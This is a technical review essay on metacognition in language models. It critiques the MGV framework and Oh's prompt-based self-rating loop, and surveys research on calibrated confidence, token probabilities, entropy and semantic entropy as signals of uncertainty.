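In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked AI programmers' use of what he called wishful mnemonics. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his main example, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The researcher is assuming what he needs to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead, then trying to convince someone that it implemented some part of understanding.

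Applying the remedy to MGV means renaming *feel* to G0034, which leaves a function that takes in the task and the previous outcomes and returns something that influences the choice of strategy. A word counter fits that description, and Oh and Gobet don't claim otherwise. But a programmer who implements the function as a word counter and keeps the name *feel* will have a system that logs word counts as felt difficulty.

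One of Mitchell's modern examples is a remark about self-monitoring by David Silver, who led the research on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. He said that people could always ask the program "how well it thinks it's doing". AlphaGo did produce a useful estimate of its chances, but the estimate was about the game, and a strong human spectator could have made one without knowing anything about the program's processing. The names of tests can mislead too. Mitchell lists benchmarks for "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" on which programs outscored people, and notes that programs can succeed on many such tests through statistical shortcuts. A benchmark for "metacognition" could have the same defect.

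*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009) summarises another of McDermott's complaints, that a researcher identifies the shortcomings of version I of a program, acts as though that amounted to having written version II, and so discourages anyone else from writing it. The complaint doesn't apply to Oh and Gobet, who claim no results for MGV, but it would apply to anyone who cited MGV as a solution to the prefix dominance trap.

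### Whether functions need mechanisms

Philosophers of science disagree about how much is missing from an account that gives functions without mechanisms. A functional analysis explains an ability by breaking it down into simpler ones, as MGV does with monitoring. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, regard such an analysis as a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full mechanistic explanation once the missing structure is filled in. If they are right, MGV is incomplete until the parts that perform its functions are identified.

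Weiskopf replies that functional models can capture real causes without describing physical parts. An experiment by Saul Sternberg illustrates this. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) takes the example from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, then a test number, and asked whether it had been on the list. They took as long to answer yes as to answer no. If they had stopped at the first match, a "yes" on a list of six would have needed 3.5 comparisons on average and a "no" six, so "yes" should have been faster. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list either way. Leaving out neurons doesn't seem to weaken this explanation.

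A reader makes a similar case in a comment on *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post in which Piccinini presented a draft of the paper. According to the reader, Newell and Simon's account of how people solve arithmetic puzzles written in letters predicts people's behaviour about 90% of the time, which would be a striking accident if the account explained nothing.

Rumana defends Piccinini and Craver's argument only for full explanations of why a particular individual behaved as they did on one occasion. Explanations of general patterns, or of why one thing happened rather than another, can leave the parts out.

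The case for leaving the parts out is strongest when the ability already exists, as it did in Sternberg's volunteers. MGV is partly a proposal for building something, and a builder can't leave them out. Anyone who claims that a system contains an explicit monitor can't leave them out either, because that claim is about an identifiable part. Weiskopf's argument still matters to the builder, because it implies that the part needn't resemble anything in the brain. Sternberg's method is also useful, because a network's behaviour alone can sometimes rule out a design.

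### Deriving a monitor instead of translating one

Resource-rational analysis offers the rationale that MGV lacks. It derives what a system with limited resources should do by weighing the benefits of thinking against the resources it uses. The central quantity is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from a further step of thinking, minus a penalty for the resources the step uses.

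Suppose a solver is stuck on a Countdown puzzle where a solution is worth 1 point. Another thousand tokens would raise the chance of finding one by 2 percentage points, but using them carries a penalty of 0.03 points. The net value of continuing is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so the solver should stop. The monitor supplies the estimate of 2 percentage points. The calculation also shows how accurate that estimate has to be, since an estimate of 4 percentage points would have kept the solver going.

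Researchers have used resource-rational analysis to model how people choose strategies, plan, exert mental control and, in the work of Callaway and colleagues, search memory. This kind of analysis resembles Marr's argument that a cash register should add. Oh and Gobet's translation of psychological constructs has no such argument.

The approach has also reached the training of language models. Oh and Gobet describe RaM (Rational Metareasoning), a 2024 method by De Sabbata and colleagues that scores each chain of reasoning as follows:

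reward = log(probability of the correct answer with the chain) − log(probability without it) − γ × (number of tokens)

Here γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.001 and the chain has 500 tokens, the total penalty is 0.5. If the chain raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the benefit is log 4, or about 1.39, and the reward is 0.89. If it only raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.99, the benefit is about 0.04 and the reward is −0.46. Models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems.

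They did this without a separate monitoring component, which counts against the idea that a system needs MGV's parts to adjust its effort. But RaM deals only with how long to reason, not with which method to try, which is the decision MGV's opening stage is meant to improve.

A derived policy is only as good as the assumed costs and goals, and finding the best one can itself take a lot of computation. Derivation also doesn't explain how a network would arrive at the 2% estimate. Psychology may help here, because the network could base the estimate on Flavell's three kinds of knowledge, which cover the task, the available strategies and the solver's own record. Oh and Gobet suggest combining the approaches, for example by deriving MGV's stopping thresholds from the value of computation.

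### Tests for an implementation

Five tests would provide evidence for or against the claim that a component of a language model computes the feeling of knowing.

**It tracks the construct and not a correlate.** Marr complained that people called certain visual cells "blob detectors" although they also respond to lines, edges and pairs of blobs. A supposed feeling of knowing might likewise respond to the length of the question. To test this, a researcher can score it on questions of equal length, and can also pad an easy question with irrelevant words to see whether the feeling-of-knowing score drops. The model's skill at the task is another confound, and Liu and colleagues describe a correction for it from signal detection theory. d′ measures performance on the task, and meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′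 is 1.2, their ratio is 0.6, so confidence is less informative than the model's performance would allow.

A signal for feeling of knowing should differ from the signals for other constructs, such as confidence. A person can have a strong feeling of knowing and no answer to be confident in. The component should therefore predict, better than a confidence signal does, whether a model that has failed to produce an answer can pick it out of a list. If one number measures feeling of knowing and confidence equally well, the system may have a single general signal with two labels.

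**Changing the signal changes behaviour as specified.** With the question held fixed, raising FOK⁺ should make fruitless searches longer, and raising FOK⁻ should make "don't know" answers quicker. Weiskopf describes a similar test for psychologist Amos Tversky's formula, in which the similarity of two things depends on the features they share minus the features they don't. Researchers can support a causal reading of the formula by varying the features and recording how people's similarity ratings change. Engineers can run a more direct test, because they can often set the internal signal themselves.

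**Removing the monitor does the predicted damage.** A system without a feeling of knowing should still recall everything it could before, provided it is made to keep searching. If it controls when to stop, it should waste time on hopeless questions and abandon some promising ones. If recall collapses as well, the monitor was probably doing part of the task itself. Removing randomly chosen parts of the same size gives a baseline for how much damage any removal does.

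A monitor fitted to trivia questions should also work on chemistry questions without being refitted. Mitchell describes how trained networks learn statistical associations that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons, and these tend to fail when the situation differs from the training data. A monitor that fails this test may still be useful on its original task, but its designer would have little reason to call its output a feeling of knowing.

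## Asking the model to rate itself

The simplest way to implement *feel* and *assess* is to ask the model for a number and have a program act on the reply. For example, the program might ask the model to rate from 0 to 1 how hard a problem looks, and allow a longer solution if the rating is above 0.5. This needs no training and no access to the network's internals. Oh (2025) built MGV's Flavell loop this way in *Before you ‹think›, monitor* and tested it on school arithmetic.

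### The loop as four prompts

Each cycle makes four calls to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

1. The monitoring prompt tells the model to analyse the problem without solving it. The model lists two or three keywords for the mathematics involved and rates the difficulty from 0 to 1.
2. The model sees the keywords, the difficulty and a fixed list of strategies, and picks one strategy.
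3. The model solves the problem step by step with that strategy. The program limits the solution to 400 + 400 × difficulty tokens and sets the temperature to 0.3 + 0.2 × difficulty.
4. The model rates its solution from 0 to 1 on coherence (do the steps connect?), plausibility (is the approach reasonable?), consistency (are the calculations correct?) and goal-conduciveness (does it answer the question?). It also explains the scores in two or three sentences.

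Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled. A problem rated 0.5 gets a limit of 600 tokens and a temperature of 0.4.

If the four scores average at least 0.85, the program stops. Otherwise it starts another cycle, up to three. The new monitoring prompt includes the scores and a statement that low scores suggest the problem is harder than the model first estimated. If no solution reaches 0.85, the program returns the one with the highest average.

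Averaging the scores can hide the most important one. Scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 1.0 average 0.85, so the program would accept a solution even though the model rated its calculations only 0.4.

| Part of the specification | Oh's version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle of monitoring, generation and verification | Four prompts | Implemented |
| One cycle influences the next | Later prompts include the scores and the failed attempt | Implemented |
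| Difficulty from *feel* ⊕ *assess* | One number written by the model | Simplified |
| Knowledge of strategies | A fixed list | Simplified |
| Two-phase choice of strategy | Keywords, then one choice from the list | Simplified |
| A check that suits the experience | All four checks every time | Simplified |
| Test of whether the goal is reached | Mean self-rating of 0.85, or three cycles | Simplified |
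| A goal separate from the task | None | Dropped |
| Knowledge of oneself and of tasks | None | Dropped |
| Updates to stored knowledge | None | Dropped |
| Nelson and Narens's study and recall algorithms | None | Dropped |

The three-cycle limit prevents the endless search that the printed equations allow. Oh added the effect of difficulty on length and temperature. *Feel* and *assess* are implemented as whatever number the model writes when prompted to "assess the challenge level", so difficulty is still undefined.

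The strategies are also limited. Oh describes 20, but the printed prompt lists 19, several of them near-repeats, such as "percentage calculations" and "percentage calculation". Most name an operation or a topic, like "multiplication" or "linear equations". None resembles working backwards from the target, so the model is closer to labelling the problem than to choosing an approach.

### What the experiment shows

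Oh ran the loop on 659 problems randomly chosen from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One baseline, Self-Refine, has the model criticise and rewrite its own solution. The other, Self-Verification, generates three candidate answers, then hides a number from the problem and checks whether the model can recover it from each answer.

| Method | Correct | Average attempts | Seconds per problem |
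|---|---|---|---|
| MGV (Flavell loop) | 75.42% | 1.3 | 9.60 |
| Self-Refine | 68.44% | 2.0 | 6.98 |
| Self-Verification | 67.07% | 1.2 | 7.52 |

MGV solved 46 more problems than Self-Refine. If the problems count as independent trials, that gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck, although Oh ran each method only once. It is much less clear that monitoring produced the gain.

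The strategy list could also explain MGV's results. GPT-4 produced it in earlier research by labelling the skills that GSM8K problems require, so MGV had hints that a stronger model had made for this test, while the baselines had none. MGV also used more time per problem, and Oh didn't test a version without the monitor.

The difficulty rating can help in only a few ways. MGV's solving step gets at most 800 tokens, while the baselines always get 800, and the prompt doesn't mention the limit. In the first cycle, the rating can therefore affect the solution only by cutting it short, moving the temperature between 0.3 and 0.5, or influencing the choice of strategy.

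Oh takes the low number of attempts as tentative evidence that monitoring helps avoid the prefix dominance trap. But Self-Verification needed even fewer attempts and was the least accurate. The number of attempts also depends on how highly the model rates its own solutions, since a model that gives every solution 0.9 always stops after one attempt.

A better test would keep all four calls, replace the difficulty rating with a random number, and give the baselines the strategy list. It would also measure how well the ratings separate problems the model gets right from those it gets wrong, which Oh doesn't report. Oh calls the results preliminary, says they need testing beyond arithmetic, and describes self-verification as "fundamentally unreliable".

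### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A program can use the probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer instead of asking the model how confident it is. Oh cites a 2023 study by Xiong and colleagues as evidence that such measures separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. The models in that study are several generations old, but later results for small open models are mostly consistent with it. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the size range of Oh's model, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their logits separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of several language models, average stated confidence was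 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token-based confidence on the same items.

How token probabilities compare with stated confidence depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer when its probability is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and varied only that text, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, but 0.568 after the bare question. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702.

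One likely reason is that a chat model given a bare question tends to begin with a full sentence, so even a correct one-word answer gets a low probability. A monitor that reads probabilities while the model is answering would avoid this problem, so the results still support using token probabilities for that purpose.

Liu and colleagues compare token probabilities with stated confidence using the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which adjusts for skill at the task. The ratio is roughly 0.85 to 1.05 with token probabilities in one study and 0.62 to 0.92 with stated confidence in another. The studies used different models and tasks, so some of the difference may not be due to the method.

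The rating scale also causes problems. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that when six models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, three values made up 78% to 92% of the replies. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. If Llama's ratings cluster in a similar way, Oh's stopping rule may depend largely on which of two round numbers Llama tends to give, since four scores of 0.8 trigger another attempt and four scores of 0.9 end the search.

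### Where the number comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence that a model's confidence rating is based on information about its own answer, and does not just imitate how people talk about confidence. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, giving it trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asking how confident it was.

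They traced the rating to the hidden state at the line break right after the answer. When they copied that state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. Preventing the position that produces the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. In a version with a short prompt, cutting that position off from the line break changed up to about 21% of the ratings. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer as it finishes, store the result and retrieve it when asked.

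This evaluation reflects more than the token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Still, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly worse than token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. An internal state can therefore cause the rating and still be a mediocre estimate of success. The experiments also concern confidence in a finished answer, so they don't show what produces a difficulty rating like Oh's, which the model gives before any attempt.

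Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied confidence before an answer in three families of small models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They found one direction in the hidden states that predicts whether the model will be right and another that predicts the confidence it will state. The two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. This suggests that these models have information about their chances of being right that is largely missing from their ratings. It doesn't prove that the ratings are unrelated to accuracy, because directions at right angles can still give correlated readings.

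It also matters whether the prompt asks the model to solve the problem and rate itself in the same reply. Miao and Ungar compared directions for high confidence and high accuracy, calculated separately for each type of prompt. The similarity between them was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it did both tasks in one reply. Oh's design avoids this by asking for difficulty in a separate call.

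It may also be wrong to assume that a model has one internal confidence for its words to match. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) estimated confidence from the same chains of reasoning in three ways. On a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time. Its average confidence was 0.82 when estimated using hidden states, 0.61 using token probabilities, and 0.70 using agreement between repeated samples. The three scales aren't strictly comparable, but the estimates also led to different conclusions about how faithfully the models expressed their confidence.

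### Whether longer reasoning inflates confidence

A long chain of reasoning might make a model surer of a wrong answer, because each step builds on the ones before it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that this happens once the reasoning passes some length. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, the model Oh used, 47 trick questions under four prompts, which ranged from "answer directly" to instructions to explore several approaches and check the work.

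The model's average confidence was 49 percentage points above its accuracy without reasoning and 25 points above with the most reasoning, so the figures don't support a general drift towards overconfidence. The gap narrowed because accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while stated confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%.

The evidence for drift is the expected calibration error, which they report as worst after brief reasoning. But the errors they report are impossibly small. The calibration error averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap, yet with the most reasoning they report an error of 0.015 and an overall gap of 0.245. They could also score only 574 of 1,368 replies, and a model may be more likely to give a reply that a program can't score when it is unsure.

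*Don't Think Twice!* (2025) reports a clearer rise in overconfidence. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence on statements from climate reports rose from 6% to 21.3%. However, the model was predicting how confident human experts were in each statement, so the result may not carry over to a model's confidence in its own work.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found the opposite trend when they asked GPT-5 for confidence in its own answers. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Brier scores also improve when a model gets more answers right, so this isn't purely a gain in calibration. Liu and colleagues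 cite another study in which long reasoning made self-assessment less accurate, but it covered only tasks that involve manipulating digits. The effect seems to vary with the model and the task, and a designer would have to measure it for each system.

### How good current models are

The newer results are much better than Oh's choice of model would suggest, but very uneven. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples, a common method that takes ten times as much computation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers on all six benchmarks, which covered reasoning, coding and questions about images, and its calibration errors were between 0.025 and 0.075. The stated confidence of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, did worse than agreement among the samples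 on every benchmark.

Other tests show similar differences between models:

- *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an AUROC of 0.806 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPT-5.4 only 0.649.
- On mathematics problems that included GSM8K, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.557 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.
- In a test of question answering by agents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the 90–100% confidence band, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more.
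- Five of the 15 models in ConfidenceBench had a worse Brier score than someone who guesses at random and always states 25%.

Few of these comparisons include token probabilities, because most companies don't provide them for their best models. The evidence that token probabilities are better therefore comes mainly from small open models, whose stated confidence is especially poor.

To check that the ratings don't just track how hard each question is, Zhang and colleagues compared only attempts at questions that three other models had found equally hard. Stated confidence still had an AUROC of about 0.74, whereas a measure of shared difficulty alone would score 0.5. The rating therefore reflects something about the answer and not just the question, though the model may get this information by rereading its answer as an outsider would.

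Zhang and colleagues also improved the ratings without access to the network. Their program keeps a graded record of the model's past attempts and looks up how often the model succeeded on similar tasks when it stated similar confidence. The program then shows the model this record, has it revise its rating, and averages the two estimates. On AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps and failed runs can look successful, average AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.86. The record supplies the self-knowledge that Flavell described and Oh left out. The grades have to come from outside the model, since a record filled with the model's own grades did worse than one with no grades.

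### Predicting success before trying

The strongest argument for prompted ratings is that they can be useful regardless of how the model produces them. A program that decides whether to attempt a task, retry it or call a stronger model needs a number that predicts success, and it can get one by prompting any model that answers questions.

Models' ratings before an attempt tend to be too high, but they can still help predict which tasks a model will solve. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. All of them overestimated their success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which used command-line tasks, predicted success was 13 percentage points above actual success for GLM-5.2 and 38 points above for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.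 Rescaling can correct overestimates like these if the ratings reliably rank tasks by the model's chance of success.

Recent models can predict their own performance very well on some tasks. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the writer of an anonymous text. They also gave the models only the writers' names and asked how well they knew each one. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of the stories by people it said it knew well, and of under 2% of the texts by people it said it didn't know at all. The rating resembles a feeling of knowing, because it doesn't depend on having found the answer. But a writer's fame would predict much the same results, so Opus 5.5 may be basing its ratings on what it knows about the writer rather than on any reading of its own memory.

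## Logits and entropy as proxies

A program can also estimate a model's uncertainty without asking it anything, by using the probabilities the model already computes for every possible next token. A few lines of code can turn these probabilities into a score that stands in for *feel* or *assess*, but it is harder to establish what the score measures.

### Two readings of one distribution

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

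H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Natural logarithms give the entropy in nats. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. The entropy would be zero if one token had all the probability, and log 3, or 1.10 nats, if all three were equally likely.

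The logit difference compares two candidate answers, as when a model must reply A or B. It is the logit of A minus the logit of B. Its sign gives the answer the model favours, and its size gives the strength of the preference. With only two candidates, the softmax formula reduces to

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|LD| / *T*))

where LD is the logit difference and *T* is the temperature. A difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.73 at temperature 2. Fitting *T* to some graded answers is one way to correct an overconfident model, though it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

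Entropy and confidence can rank predictions differently because entropy depends on the whole distribution, while confidence is the probability of a single answer. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A model that gives 0.7 to one answer and 0.1 to each of three others has a higher entropy, 0.94 nats, even though its most likely answer has a higher probability. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the confidence, while entropy is more useful for checking whether a search has narrowed.

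### Where to take the reading

The simplest option is to compute the entropy of every token as the model writes, but much of that entropy reflects uncertainty about wording. At the start of a sentence, a model may have dozens of acceptable ways to continue even when the solution is not in doubt. Entropy can also be low when the model is doing badly. In a translation into German, the token after "Schmetter" is almost certainly "ling", even if the rest of the translation is wrong.

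*Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) measures entropy at a point where the next token matters more. After each paragraph of reasoning, the method adds the token that ends the reasoning and the words "Final answer:", then computes the entropy of the next token. It then removes the addition and lets the model continue. Each measurement takes about as much computation as writing one extra token. On the problems plotted in the paper, the entropy started high, fell, and leveled off around the point where more reasoning stopped improving accuracy. Entropy measured within the reasoning was much noisier and had no clear relation to accuracy.

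A rule that stopped the reasoning once this reading settled cut token use by 12% to 22% on two mathematics benchmarks without lowering accuracy. Such rules need a threshold, but thresholds rarely carry over from one model or dataset to another, as Lee, Han and Kim (2026) point out in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*.

The reading has two other weaknesses. On hard science questions that the model couldn't solve, the reading often never settled, and the model used its whole budget. A monitor would save the most in these cases. The first token is a weak guide to a long answer, such as a computer program.

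The entropy doesn't have to be measured in the model that is doing the reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, as text, to a local model with 4 billion parameters and used that model's entropy to decide when Claude should stop. This is convenient when a company doesn't provide logits. It also suggests that much of what the entropy tracks is in the text, available to any competent reader, rather than in the internal state of the model that wrote it.

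A third option is to average over the whole chain of reasoning. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, start from a score for each token:

token confidence = −(1/*k*) × (sum of the log probabilities of the *k* most likely tokens)

The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens then have tiny probabilities, and the minus sign turns their large negative logarithms into large positive numbers. With *k* = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a score of 2.31, while an even split gives 0.69.

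Averaging confidence over a whole chain can hide a brief drop. If confidence falls from 2 to 1 for 1,000 tokens of a 20,000-token chain, the average falls only to 1.95. Fu and colleagues therefore tried two narrower scores. One averages the least confident tenth of the chain's overlapping stretches, and the other uses only the last 2,048 tokens. On 30 competition problems with 4,096 attempts each, both scores separated right attempts from wrong ones better than the overall average.

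They then generated 512 attempts at each problem, kept the most confident tenth, and weighted their votes by confidence. Using the score for the last 2,048 tokens, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B reached 99.9% on the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 97.0% for a plain majority vote. On the HMMT 2025 competition, the same method lowered the model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%, so the most confident attempts aren't always the best ones.

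The way token probabilities are summarized can also make little difference. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores each chain by its least likely tokens, but using the average log probability of all the tokens instead hardly changes the rankings (the correlation is 0.983).

### Entropy over meanings

The entropy over a model's replies can be the same whether the model is uncertain about the wording or about the answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and writes "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half. The entropy over these two replies is 0.69 nats, the same as for a model that writes "Paris" half the time and "Rome" the other half, though only the second model is uncertain about the answer.

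Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping replies with the same meaning before computing the entropy. Their method has three steps:

1. The program samples ten replies to the same question.
2. A language model judges, for pairs of replies, whether each implies the other in the context of the question. If both do, the replies go into the same group.
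3. The program adds up the probabilities of the replies in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes the entropy over groups.

The formula is the same as before, but it uses the probability of each meaning instead of each token. The first model now has an entropy of zero, and the second still has 0.69 nats. If the logits aren't available, the program can estimate the probabilities by counting the replies with each meaning. If seven of ten replies mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is again 0.80 nats.

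Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It had an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. A classifier trained on the models' hidden states had 0.687, even though it used graded examples and semantic entropy did not.

The program can group answers wrongly. Asked when a television service was launched, a model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in different groups and reported uncertainty, though most people would accept either answer. Whether two answers count as the same depends on why somebody asked the question, and the program doesn't have that information.

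Measuring semantic entropy takes extra steps for long answers, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

Semantic entropy takes far more computation than reading a single token. It also describes the question more than any particular reply, because the program gets the same value whichever of the ten replies the user sees.

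### Confident errors

All these measures assume that a model spreads its probability more widely when it is likely to be wrong. A model that has learned a common misconception may answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for the capital of Australia, and its semantic entropy is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases and limit their method to *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

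Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this exclusion matters. They took a model's most likely answer to each question, sampled 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. For four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors were inconsistent and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent.

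Part of that drop follows from the definition. Tan and colleagues chose errors where the samples agreed, so the entropy must be close to zero, and correct answers can't score much lower. The selection didn't use token probabilities, so the drop in their AUROC, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, is more informative.

In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, entropy will detect a shrinking share of their mistakes. A second model may help catch self-consistent errors, since these tend to differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

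A good AUROC can hide these errors. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on trivia questions with four small models and found AUROCs from 0.752 to 0.884. Qwen3-4B had 0.844, but many of its answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of almost exactly zero. No threshold can separate answers with the same score. This matters most when a system should answer only if it is very likely to be right. When entropy was used to choose which biomedical questions Ministral 8B answered, at least 15% of its answers were wrong unless it declined nearly every question. Adding a classifier that reads hidden states lowered this minimum error rate.

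### What training does to the probabilities

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. This second stage, called post-training, changes what the model's probabilities mean.

Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time, and the model can't tell which case it is facing. Training on text prediction penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct continuation. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6, so this training rewards probabilities that match how often each answer is right. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong grades rewards certainty instead. A model that always answers A earns 0.60 on average, while one that answers A 60% of the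 time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

The measurements are largely consistent with this. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

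Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are well calibrated because training corrects simple errors in confidence. If a model were 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time, a small adjustment would improve its predictions, and training should already have made it. But a model can make that adjustment only if, before it writes the first word, it has information about how likely it is to end up with each answer. They expect calibration to fail where this information is hard to compute, such as when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning that the model hasn't written yet. They proved one step of the argument and have partial support for the others. If they are right, good calibration in a base model is indirect evidence that the model has something like an early forecast of which answer it will give, though not of whether that answer is correct.

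Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, followed Qwen3-8B through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Its calibration error, counting only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The chat format contributes too. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

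The damage is at least partly reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it further in three separate ways. Imitating good examples reduced the calibration error to 0.034. More reinforcement learning left it at 0.135, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, followed a similar pattern. Rescaling with a temperature may also be enough if the ranking of answers is still good.

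Written reasoning also makes the probability of the answer token a less reliable proxy for confidence. Once a model has written that the answer must be B, the next "B" has a probability close to 1, which reflects consistency with the text more than the strength of the case for B. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that the probability of the final answer token varied little across sampled responses, so there were no better-calibrated responses for reinforcement learning to reinforce. A monitor that uses a reasoning model's logits therefore has to read them before the model states its conclusion.

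### One number for three judgements

MGV distinguishes difficulty, feeling of knowing and confidence, and Liu and colleagues also list the last two as separate experiences. A designer who uses entropy as a proxy for all three will get the wrong answer in some ordinary cases.

Entropy is an unreliable proxy for difficulty. A model asked to name any French city has many good replies, so entropy is high even though the task is easy. Semantic entropy is high too, because Lyon and Marseille are different answers. A trick question can produce low entropy and a high failure rate.

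Entropy is near zero both when a model is certain to write "I don't know" and when it is certain to write the correct name. In MGV, the feeling-of-knowing (FOK) signals differ between these cases. The first has a high FOK⁻ and the second a high FOK⁺, which lead to opposite decisions about whether to search.

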